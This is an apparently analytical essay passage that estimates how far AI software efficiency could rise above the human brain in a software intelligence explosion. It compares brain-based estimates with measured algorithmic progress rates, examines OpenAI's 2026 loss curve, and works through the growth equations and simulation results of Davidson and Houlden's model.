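It isn't clear what counts as a data point for a brain, either. A second of experience contains much more information than one token. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, divides a long life into about 10¹⁰ moments of a fifth of a second each. The visual input from each moment compresses to about 10⁵ bits, so a lifetime supplies about 10¹⁵ bits. The essay also estimates that the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses can store 10¹⁵ bits, at about 5 bits each, and Cannell thinks the match is probably not a coincidence. If each bit counted as a data point, the brain would have about ten data points per synapse, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and would hardly be undertrained.

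Counting bits is no better justified than counting seconds, because a bit of an image is usually less useful than a token of text, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. A match between what the brain takes in and what it can store also concerns memory, whereas the estimate is about operations. A brain could have just enough storage to remember a lifetime and still use more operations than necessary to learn from it. Even so, the choice of unit changes the largest item on the list by several OOMs.

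A weaker version of the argument does not need Chinchilla. Davidson and Houlden point out that animals do not live long enough to learn for thousands of years, so evolution had to build a brain that works well after a short period of learning. But developers can train a network for as many steps as they like. Removing that limit probably brings some gain, and the low figure of ten times is a plausible guess at its size. The high figure depends on a formula that makes a wrong prediction about people.

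### Objections to the guesses

Readers on LessWrong questioned Davidson about where the numbers came from. One complained that the model was far more detailed than the knowledge behind its inputs. The paper allows for a gain of 3 to 30 times from better learning rules, and this reader asked why it couldn't be 300 times or 3 million. The known physical limits hardly constrain this figure. The top figure for data quality is 300, and nothing in the paper rules out 3,000 either.

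Davidson largely conceded this. He had interviewed various people about how learning could improve beyond the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then asked others to review the results. The entry for learning rules was in effect a catch-all for other possible improvements. He had added it because a reviewer pointed out that there could be some, and leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards. He agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed, and thought a week of further research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially. The published version warns that the real gains from better learning rules and from escaping physical constraints could plausibly exceed its upper figures.

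The reader also worried that a long paper with equations and a simulation may persuade people that its authors know how large an intelligence explosion would be, when on this point they had mostly asked people to guess. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that writing it out lets others replace his numbers with their own. He also pointed to the paper's many warnings and removed the word "exactly" from a description of what it estimates. He did not accept that the paper contains no evidence about the size of an explosion. Its estimates for undertraining, irrelevant data and human variation are based on reasons that anyone can check. Even the interviews provide some evidence, because they turned up several large improvements on the brain when they could have turned up none.

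That last point is fair but limited. If knowledgeable people had struggled to name anything the brain does badly, that would have been some reason to think the ceiling was close. But a list of plausible improvements is better evidence that software can improve on the brain than of how large the improvement could be. The lower figures are therefore easier to defend than the upper ones, because defending an upper figure would require a reason why no larger gain is possible.

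Another commenter doubted that 14 OOMs was extreme, because nobody has experience with the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology. The cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the gains on his list start from the brain. He and Houlden had also noted that training efficiency for a model at GPT-2's level improved by about 2 OOMs in three years, and that they knew of no much bigger gain that was well supported. The commenter replied that this was a downward gain, while the ceiling estimate concerns upward gains. Davidson accepted that this weakened the case for a low upper bound.

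When Davidson raised the simulation's maximum gain in software efficiency beyond the human brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one year rose by only about ten percentage points.

### The case that brains are already efficient

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the most detailed case for the opposite view, that evolution has left little room for improvement. Much of it concerns energy, and it concludes that the brain is within about one OOM of the practical limit for a machine of its size. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes that conclusion. This dispute, like Landauer's limit, matters for hardware but not for the software ceiling.

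*Brain Efficiency* predicts a slow takeoff because matching the brain would use up most of the remaining improvement in chips. A comment on the essay questions whether hardware comes first and suggests that the first step is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's. The part of the essay relevant to software is its discussion of how efficiently brains learn.

In the essay, Cannell compares people with the AI systems of the time. Image classifiers matched trained people on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, using about 100 labelled examples per category. People had first looked at perhaps a billion unlabelled images. The brain was far ahead in language. Scaling trends suggested that a GPT-style model would need 3 to 4 OOMs more words than a person hears or reads to reach human performance, though Cannell attributes some of this gap to the poor quality of internet text.

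The Go comparison in *Brain Efficiency* contains an arithmetic error. According to the essay, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions after 4 million positions, or about 40,000 games, which is as many as a professional plays in ten years. But the essay bases this figure on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions. At about 100 positions a game, AlphaZero needed some 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional. The corrected figure favors the brain and agrees with Cannell's later remark, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, that AlphaZero trained on far more games than any expert.

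All of this is evidence that brains learned at least as efficiently as the AI of the early 2020s, which Davidson and Houlden also assume when they put the brain 4 OOMs ahead of ASARA. But it isn't evidence that brains are near the ceiling, because comparing two learners can only show which is better, not how good another could be.

Cannell's argument from convergence is stronger. Nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants. He argues that these lineages arrived at similar solutions, and that AI researchers later arrived at them too, with neural networks that approximate ideal statistical inference. A far better design, if one exists, would have to be in an isolated part of the space of designs that evolution and AI researchers had both missed. He adds that programmers have usually needed only a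 few years to get the most out of each new games console, so software doesn't lag far behind hardware for long.

The two searches were less independent than this suggests. AI researchers borrowed neural networks from biology, and Cannell himself describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain. Whales, elephants and people also have brains made of the same slow cells and inherit much of the same developmental machinery. The similarity of their brains may show only what works best under those conditions, which don't apply in a data centre.

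Cannell also used the convergence argument to answer a scenario in which one radically different design suddenly gains many OOMs, making an AI vastly more capable within days or hours. Davidson and Houlden's total doesn't require such a discovery, because seven separate tenfold improvements, none of them revolutionary, would add up to 7 OOMs.

In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reader objects that if brains were already efficient, people should not have become so much more capable than chimpanzees. Cannell answers that a human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up somewhat and trained for longer, and that language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned. He thinks this transition can happen only once. If he is right, the difference between people and chimpanzees came mostly from more computation and much better data. That suggests better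 data, which counts as software, can matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence for a better learning algorithm.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Brain Efficiency* concludes that the brain is about as good as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres and 10 billion moments of experience. It does not assess how well suited the mind's learned algorithms are to important tasks. Most of the gains in the table come from removing limits like these. More data, more relevant data, better data and better coordination would help even a learner with a perfect algorithm, and together they account for 2.4 to 9.5 of the OOMs. If evolution had left nothing to gain from the other three items, the total above the brain would fall by only 1.4 to 4.5 OOMs.

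The gap between ASARA and the brain would also remain, and Cannell's view affects this part of the estimate most. He reports finding potential improvements worth perhaps a few OOMs, but expects developers to need much of that just to reach powerful general AI. On that view, the first AI researcher would already learn nearly as efficiently as a person, and developers would have used up most of the 4 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden place between ASARA and the brain before the explosion began. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, who expects AI to improve itself within a few years, guesses that software has 1 to 3 OOMs left before further progress needs new hardware. That guess is well below the minimum of 6, though it is no more based on calculation than the upper figures in the table.

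## What measured progress says about the distance left

AI software has improved by several orders of magnitude (OOMs) since 2012, and researchers have so far found no lasting slowdown. These gains have been observed, unlike guesses about an ideal learner. But most published rates include something besides software, and even a perfect record of past progress would not be enough to determine how high the ceiling is.

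### Counting operations

The simplest way to measure software progress is to choose a level of performance and count the operations that each year's software needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that by 2019 a newer network could match AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, with 44 times fewer training operations, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. That figure excludes gains from faster and cheaper chips. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers and found a faster rate, about 2.5-fold a year.

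In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year. The effect of the year captures everything except the number of parameters and the amount of data, so it includes cleaner data as well as better network designs. The estimated effect was about threefold a year. After a recalculation with newer data, Epoch AI's review of software progress gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

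Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are hard to use over long periods because models soon get nearly every question right. In 2025, Ho and a different team addressed this by putting many models and benchmarks on one scale, a method Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching. If a 2022 model and a 2024 model have no test in common, a 2023 model that shares tests with both can link them. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability on this scale fell about sixfold a year, ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. A simpler regression on the same data gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold.

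The ranges are so wide because companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and few models reach any given score. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from those two models alone gives a gain of 5¹², or 240-million-fold, a year. Ho's 2024 model also assumes that every company has equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

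The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is the author's personal view, not an official Epoch AI estimate. It is higher than most published estimates because it is meant to include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after a model has learned to predict text. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained roughly another factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests.

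These are nearly all downward gains, while an intelligence explosion depends on upward ones. In one upward comparison from Epoch AI's review, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The review estimates the gain at 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on the trend among such models. This estimate may be too high, because the computation figures leave out any larger model that helped to produce the training data.

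### Falling prices

Prices have fallen faster than operation counts. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price customers paid to run a model that reached a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated an average fall of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

Prices depend on much more than software, including better chips, more efficient serving and competition between sellers, as Genewein and colleagues point out. They estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year. Dividing the 13-fold price fall by 1.5 leaves a factor of nearly nine, which still includes the effects of thinner profit margins and small models distilled from large ones. Gundlach's team tried to remove some of these effects by looking only at open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, which left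 a factor of about three a year.

Gundlach's figure is close to Ho's threefold for training and to a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions the match only as a joke, and argues that the three numbers reflect quite different developments. For example, the price of running a model can fall while training efficiency gets worse. A developer can train a small network on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which makes the model cheaper to run but increases the computation needed to train it.

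### Better data and better networks

Most estimates, including Davidson and Houlden's, count better data as software progress, but it matters whether the gains came from data or from better recipes for building and training models. Patel and Han (2026) separated the two by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They then combined old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, trained models using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

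Over the six years, better data produced a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's review would imply a million-fold gain over nearly the same period, between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The review's author finds a gain that large hard to explain by changes in network design.

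Part of the difference arises because Patel and Han could test only public methods and left out post-training. The small size of their models also contributes. They argue that model research mainly made huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test at 10¹⁹ operations is too small to detect that benefit. Small tests may instead overstate gains from better data, because bad text hurts a small network, with its limited capacity, more than a large one.

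If data is the main source of progress, progress could plausibly level off, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of human text only up to a point. Synthetic data, which models generate, may extend the stock, but Patel and Han did not test whether it does. They think automated researchers could speed up work on training data, because an AI can compare training sets by simple trial and error.

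### Gains that grow with the training run

The Transformer's growing advantage over the older LSTM design complicates long-run estimates. The evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tried to explain a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models, the combined loss in efficiency was less than tenfold. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

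Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and from the Chinchilla rule, which changed the balance between parameters and data. The value of both changes depends on scale. According to Epoch AI's review, extending the experimental trends to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, and a more careful calculation gives 2.23-fold a year. The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷, so the trends are extended to at least 100,000 times the compute tested.

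The Transformer was introduced in 2017, and its measured advantage kept rising without new discoveries because companies trained larger models. In a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, training runs would stop growing. A company would keep the advantage it already had, but any further efficiency gains would have to come from new discoveries.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by sorting innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances help models of every size, while compute-dependent ones help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. Josephson's team added three compute-independent innovations to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2: layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady size; rotary embeddings, which track word order; and FlashAttention, which uses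 a chip's memory more efficiently. Together they gave a 3.5-fold gain. Josephson estimates that the Transformer, a compute-dependent advance, gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain in large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances.

That percentage exaggerates the contrast. Gains multiply, so it is natural to compare them in OOMs. The three small innovations' combined 3.5-fold gain is 0.54 OOMs and the Transformer's is 1 to 1.7, so the small innovations contribute between a quarter and a third of the total. Josephson also relied on the literature to classify most advances instead of testing them at several sizes, and he did not study post-training.

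His example of progress under a hardware constraint is DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company that export controls had cut off from the best chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most valuable methods were compute-dependent, and the company still had enough chips to learn that they worked.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should train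 a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the correction removes about a quarter of the year's progress.

Between the two scales at which Gundlach's team compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as the 0.42 power of computation. A company that switched from LSTMs to Transformers and tripled its computation in the same year would therefore have overstated its gain by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.3 in Davidson's example. But such switches are rare, and once both years' models are Transformers, a yearly comparison no longer counts the design's growing advantage. A direct comparison between 2012 and 2023 methods still counts all of it. Davidson's argument therefore makes companies' internal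 yearly figures more credible, but not the long-run totals.

None of this lowers the ceiling. If AI researchers discovered a design that was a thousand times more efficient at 10²⁷ operations, they would get the whole gain on existing hardware, even if the design was useless in small experiments. The harder problem is finding such a design. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small tests, but Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" tests now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. According to Epoch AI's review, innovations with huge gains at fixed scale are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more of them already.

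### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI released an unusual record of its own progress in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, measured before any post-training. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss on text that a model has not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

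OpenAI tested 13 models on the same set of code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

If effective compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly. Loss follows a power law in computation, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. With the exponents that Jordan Hoffmann's team fitted for Chinchilla, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30% of the loss that remains above the entropy floor, so each drop is smaller than the one before. A sudden acceleration in the decline therefore means that something changed.

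The size of the change in OOMs depends on a floor that nobody has measured for this code. With those exponents, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would equal 0.5 OOMs of effective compute if the floor were zero, 1.3 if it were 0.5, and 2.4 if it were 0.65. The exponents come from internet text and may not suit code, so this range is only an illustration.

Effective compute also combines software with physical computation, and the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no sudden improvement in AI or its researchers. In this account, OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could use a backlog of computation and two years of accumulated research all at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default hypothesis. If it is right,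 part of the steep fall came from larger runs, and the software part came from research done over the previous two years. Davidson's test would help to settle the matter, because training a model with the new methods on the old amount of computation would isolate the contribution of software.

The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the break in the curve. The token change came in 2024 and the break in 2026, so the change is unlikely to explain it.

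Loss does not capture a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier.

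The break in OpenAI's loss curve does not appear in the broader capability scores. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, so a model that predicts the next token better is not always correspondingly better at solving long problems.

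Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, in three of the four capability measures it examined. The fourth measure used WeirdML, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and a straight line fit its results best. Reasoning models use more computation for each answer, so the faster rise on the other three measures is not purely a gain in software efficiency.

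### Why a trend cannot locate a ceiling

Suppose two kinds of software each start out improving tenfold a year on fixed hardware. One has a ceiling 4 OOMs above its starting point, and the other 12 OOMs above. Both follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, in which growth slows as efficiency approaches the ceiling. If efficiency starts at 1 and the ceiling is K, efficiency after t years is K × 10ᵗ / (K − 1 + 10ᵗ).

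| Year | Efficiency with a ceiling of 10⁴ | Efficiency with a ceiling of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 9,091 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 9,901 | 1,000,000 |

After three years, the software with the low ceiling has used up three-quarters of its OOMs but is only 9% behind the other, a difference too small for any of the studies above to detect. Within another three years, it has almost stopped improving, while the other has gained three more OOMs.

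A logistic curve is an unfavourable case because growth barely slows until the last OOM or so before the ceiling. The slowdown would start earlier if each year's gain, in OOMs, shrank in proportion to the room left. Under that rule, the two kinds of software would improve about 130-fold and 450-fold in three years, averaging 5-fold and 7.7-fold a year. Both averages fall within the 2-fold to 50-fold interval in Epoch AI's review.

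Longer records can rule out a little more if we assume the gradual curve, in which yearly gains shrink as the ceiling gets closer. Efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs, between 2012 and 2023. If only 2 OOMs had remained in 2023, the yearly gain would have fallen to about a third of its original size. The published rates show no such fall, and the later ones are mostly higher. But the later studies use different methods and include more post-training, and the number of researchers and the computation available to them grew enormously over the period. Growing effort can keep progress steady while each improvement becomes harder to find, which is why researchers who build growth models try to estimate returns to effort instead of extending the trend.

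A flat trend can also mislead. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's data, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At the end of 2025 this looked much like an approach to a limit, but the loss then fell faster than ever. Progress on matrix multiplication plateaued for far longer before the breakthrough of October 2026. Slow progress may mean that researchers are near a ceiling, but it can also mean they lack an idea or are working on something else. OpenAI's models kept improving through those three years because of post-training.

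### Past gains and the brain-based estimates

Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs is large compared with any gain in this record. The table shows how long gains of that size would take at four of the measured or estimated rates.

| Source of the rate | Gain a year | Total over six years | Time for 6 OOMs | Time for 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.23-fold | 2.1 OOMs | 17 years | 46 years |
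| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.9 OOMs | 13 years | 34 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.7 OOMs | 8 years | 21 years |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | 6.0 OOMs | 6 years | 16 years |

Only the fastest rate produces 6 OOMs in six years, and Patel and Han's controlled experiment found 1.6 OOMs over a period of that length. A gain of 6 OOMs is still believable at the slower rates, since the estimated gain from 2012 to 2023 was already 4.3 OOMs. A gain of 16 OOMs has no precedent in AI software at any of these rates. It could still be possible, but the case for it has to rest on the list of ways to improve on the brain, and the largest guesses in that list have the least support.

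The match is also loose because past gains were mostly downward and came while training runs were growing, whereas the brain-based estimate is for upward gains on fixed hardware. For example, Davidson and Houlden allow a 9-fold to 3,000-fold gain from better and more relevant data. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured falls within that range, but it came from filtering web pages for small networks. The predicted gain would come from preparing better training data for a system that already learns as efficiently as a person, and developers could achieve all of the measured gain without making any progress on that.

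## How growth models make progress stall near a ceiling

Anyone who adds a ceiling to a forecast has to choose how far away it is and how progress slows on the way there. Past trends don't determine either choice. Davidson and Houlden make both explicit in a simulation that extends the feedback loop in Eth and Davidson's earlier work. The assumption about how progress slows affects their results at least as much as the distance to the ceiling does.

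### From research effort to doubling times

Davidson and Houlden start from a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Research drives progress in such models, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Their version has three equations:

growth of S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = hS

S is the level of software. R is research effort, which combines cognitive labour, L, with the computation available for experiments, C. The exponent α is labour's weight in that combination. λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's efforts when they work in parallel. With λ at 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a, b, c and h are constants that fix the units and the starting speed. The third equation adds feedback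 from software to research, because once AI does the research, the supply of labour grows in proportion to software.

Computation for experiments stays fixed. Substituting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S then gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). When software doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λα). Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β. Since β equals p/r, each doubling takes

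2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent is negative when r is above 1, which makes the doublings shorter.

The new quantity, p, measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more labour. In the toy model of paper-writing AIs, p was 1, since doubling the number of researchers doubled the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, from a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With r at 3.6 it takes 14% less, and with r at 0.8 it takes 5% more.

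No value of r makes progress stop in these equations. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a by-product of using power laws. Their diminishing returns look the same at every scale, so they can slow growth indefinitely without producing a plateau.

### How a falling r ends the acceleration

Davidson and Houlden produce a plateau by lowering r. Let r₀ be the value of r when the simulation starts and N the number of software doublings between that point and the ceiling. After each doubling they subtract r₀/N from r, so r reaches zero at the ceiling.

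When software has covered a fraction x of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings, r has fallen to r₀(1 − x). Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, which happens at x = 1 − 1/r₀. That is 17% of the way to the ceiling if r₀ is 1.2, and 72% if r₀ is 3.6. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, progress accelerates for 1.8 OOMs in the first case and 7.9 in the second.

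With a ceiling, an r₀ only slightly above 1 gives very little acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency gains alone and finds a lasting acceleration in 49% of its simulations, but its model has no ceiling. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, an r₀ of 1.07 would sustain acceleration for only 7% of the distance to the ceiling, or 0.7 of the 11 orders of magnitude.

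The peak speed takes one more step. Each software doubling makes the pace of progress double p(1 − 1/r) times. Adding up these contributions from the start to the point where r reaches 1 gives a peak of about

2^(pN(1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀))

times the initial speed. N sits in the exponent, so its size matters a great deal, and the paper is unclear about it. Eleven OOMs are about 36 ordinary doublings. A footnote converts years of AI progress into doublings at a rate of four a year, which would make N 44 for a ceiling 11 years of progress away.

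The published results require about eight software doublings per year of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress. A year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and ten years equal 80. At four doublings a year, even their most distant ceiling would be only 64 doublings away, so no run could produce ten years of progress, yet 18% of their runs do so within a single year. The footnote probably counts doublings of effective compute. Davidson and Houlden treat each of these as worth two doublings of software, because it makes AI researchers more capable and also reduces the compute needed to run them. A rough calculation at eight a year also comes close to their published probabilities.

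| Software doublings per year of AI progress | N for a ceiling 11 years away | Peak speed if r₀ is 1.2 | Peak speed if r₀ is 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (exactly tenfold) | 36 | 1.1 times the initial speed | 16 times |
| 4 (the footnote) | 44 | 1.1 times | 29 times |
| 8 (implied by the results) | 88 | 1.3 times | 820 times |

Stepping through the published pseudocode one doubling at a time gives slightly higher peaks of 1.14 and 17 times when N is 36, and 1.33 and 880 times when N is 88. This is because the pseudocode lowers r only after each doubling, whereas the formula lowers it smoothly.

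At the median r₀, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over research, which Davidson and Houlden put at a factor of eight. Progress hardly accelerates after that. At the top of their range, progress peaks at a further 820 times faster, so software would double every 20 minutes, which is hard to believe. Even an r₀ of 2, with median values for everything else, gives a peak of about 130 times the recent pace of software progress, which is above Forethought's guess of 100 for the theoretical maximum.

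### Where the median run stalls

Software keeps improving after the peak but stays far below the ceiling. The table follows the pseudocode, using the median inputs and N = 88.

| Point in the run | Share of the distance covered | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 11 days |
| Peak speed, after 15 doublings | 17% | 9 days |
| End of the first year, after 35 doublings | 40% | 17 days |
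| After 49 doublings, about two and a half years in | 56% | 3 months, the pace before AI took over |
| After 66 doublings | 75% | 40 years |

Even if 11 OOMs are attainable, software in this model gains only a little over 7 of them in ten years. Progress slows more and more as software approaches the ceiling, and the final doubling would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Doubling times become this long because the rule for them contains 1/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero, and because every slowdown carries over into all later doublings.

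In a discussion of the paper, Davidson estimated that tripling the available computation would make the slow final stage run two or three times as fast. Software still would not advance much further within the year, because by then r is below 1 and progress is slowing.

### A floor on the length of each cycle

Ord examines a constraint that this model leaves out, the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. This differs from doubling time, since a single generation could bring one doubling or ten. Ord proves that, however large the improvement per generation, capability can't become infinite in finite time unless generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough.

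He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffolding in seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon run out of improvements. Designing better pretraining takes months. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, though that loop is not part of a software explosion.

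On Ord's account, growth in an explosion could first speed up as AI replaces people and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would become a fast but steady exponential, provided each generation improves AI by a similar proportion. It would then level off as AI approaches a ceiling. In that case, the peak speed depends mainly on how short a generation can get and how much each one improves AI, so a doubling every 20 minutes would be impossible for any loop that includes a long training run. Limiting the speed would slow the most extreme runs of Davidson and Houlden's simulation but barely affect the median run, in which progress never gets much faster than it was at the start.

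### What the simulation finds

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with different inputs. They draw the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 times (median 8), r from 0.4 to 3.6 (median 1.2), and p from 0.15 to 0.6. All three distributions are log-uniform, so the initial speed-up, for example, is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8. They draw the distance to the ceiling uniformly from the 6 to 16 OOMs given by their comparison with the human brain, and count each OOM as one year of AI progress.

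ASARA multiplies research labour by 900, equivalent to 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, but the initial speed-up in progress is much smaller. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and the supply of experiments is fixed. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the duplication and multiplies the pace by another 30^0.5 = 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements before ASARA arrives.

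| Version of the model | At least 3 years of progress in one year | At least 3 years in four months | At least 10 years in one year | At least 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual start | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The ceiling hardly affects the first result, since it is always at least six years of progress away. It affects the third result much more, because in 40% of the runs it is less than ten years of progress away, which rules out ten years of progress however high r is. When Davidson tested a higher maximum gain beyond the brain, the chance of 15 years of progress in four months also rose, from about zero to about 10%.

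The retraining variant makes some allowance for Ord's concern. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the time for a training run has to halve, so developers use some of their gains to speed up training. A doubling of the pace that would otherwise take five software doublings now takes six. The results barely change, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises slightly, probably because the same rule also makes slowdowns gentler. But the variant still lets training runs shrink to minutes.

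In the gradual variant, AI's contribution to research builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. A reader was surprised that this raised the chance of a very large explosion, since early AI systems should use up easy improvements. Davidson replied that the gradual version produces a slower takeoff when the inputs are unchanged. The results were faster because he and Houlden also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. They made these changes because the simulation now starts before the easy improvements happen.

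### Counting the ceiling twice

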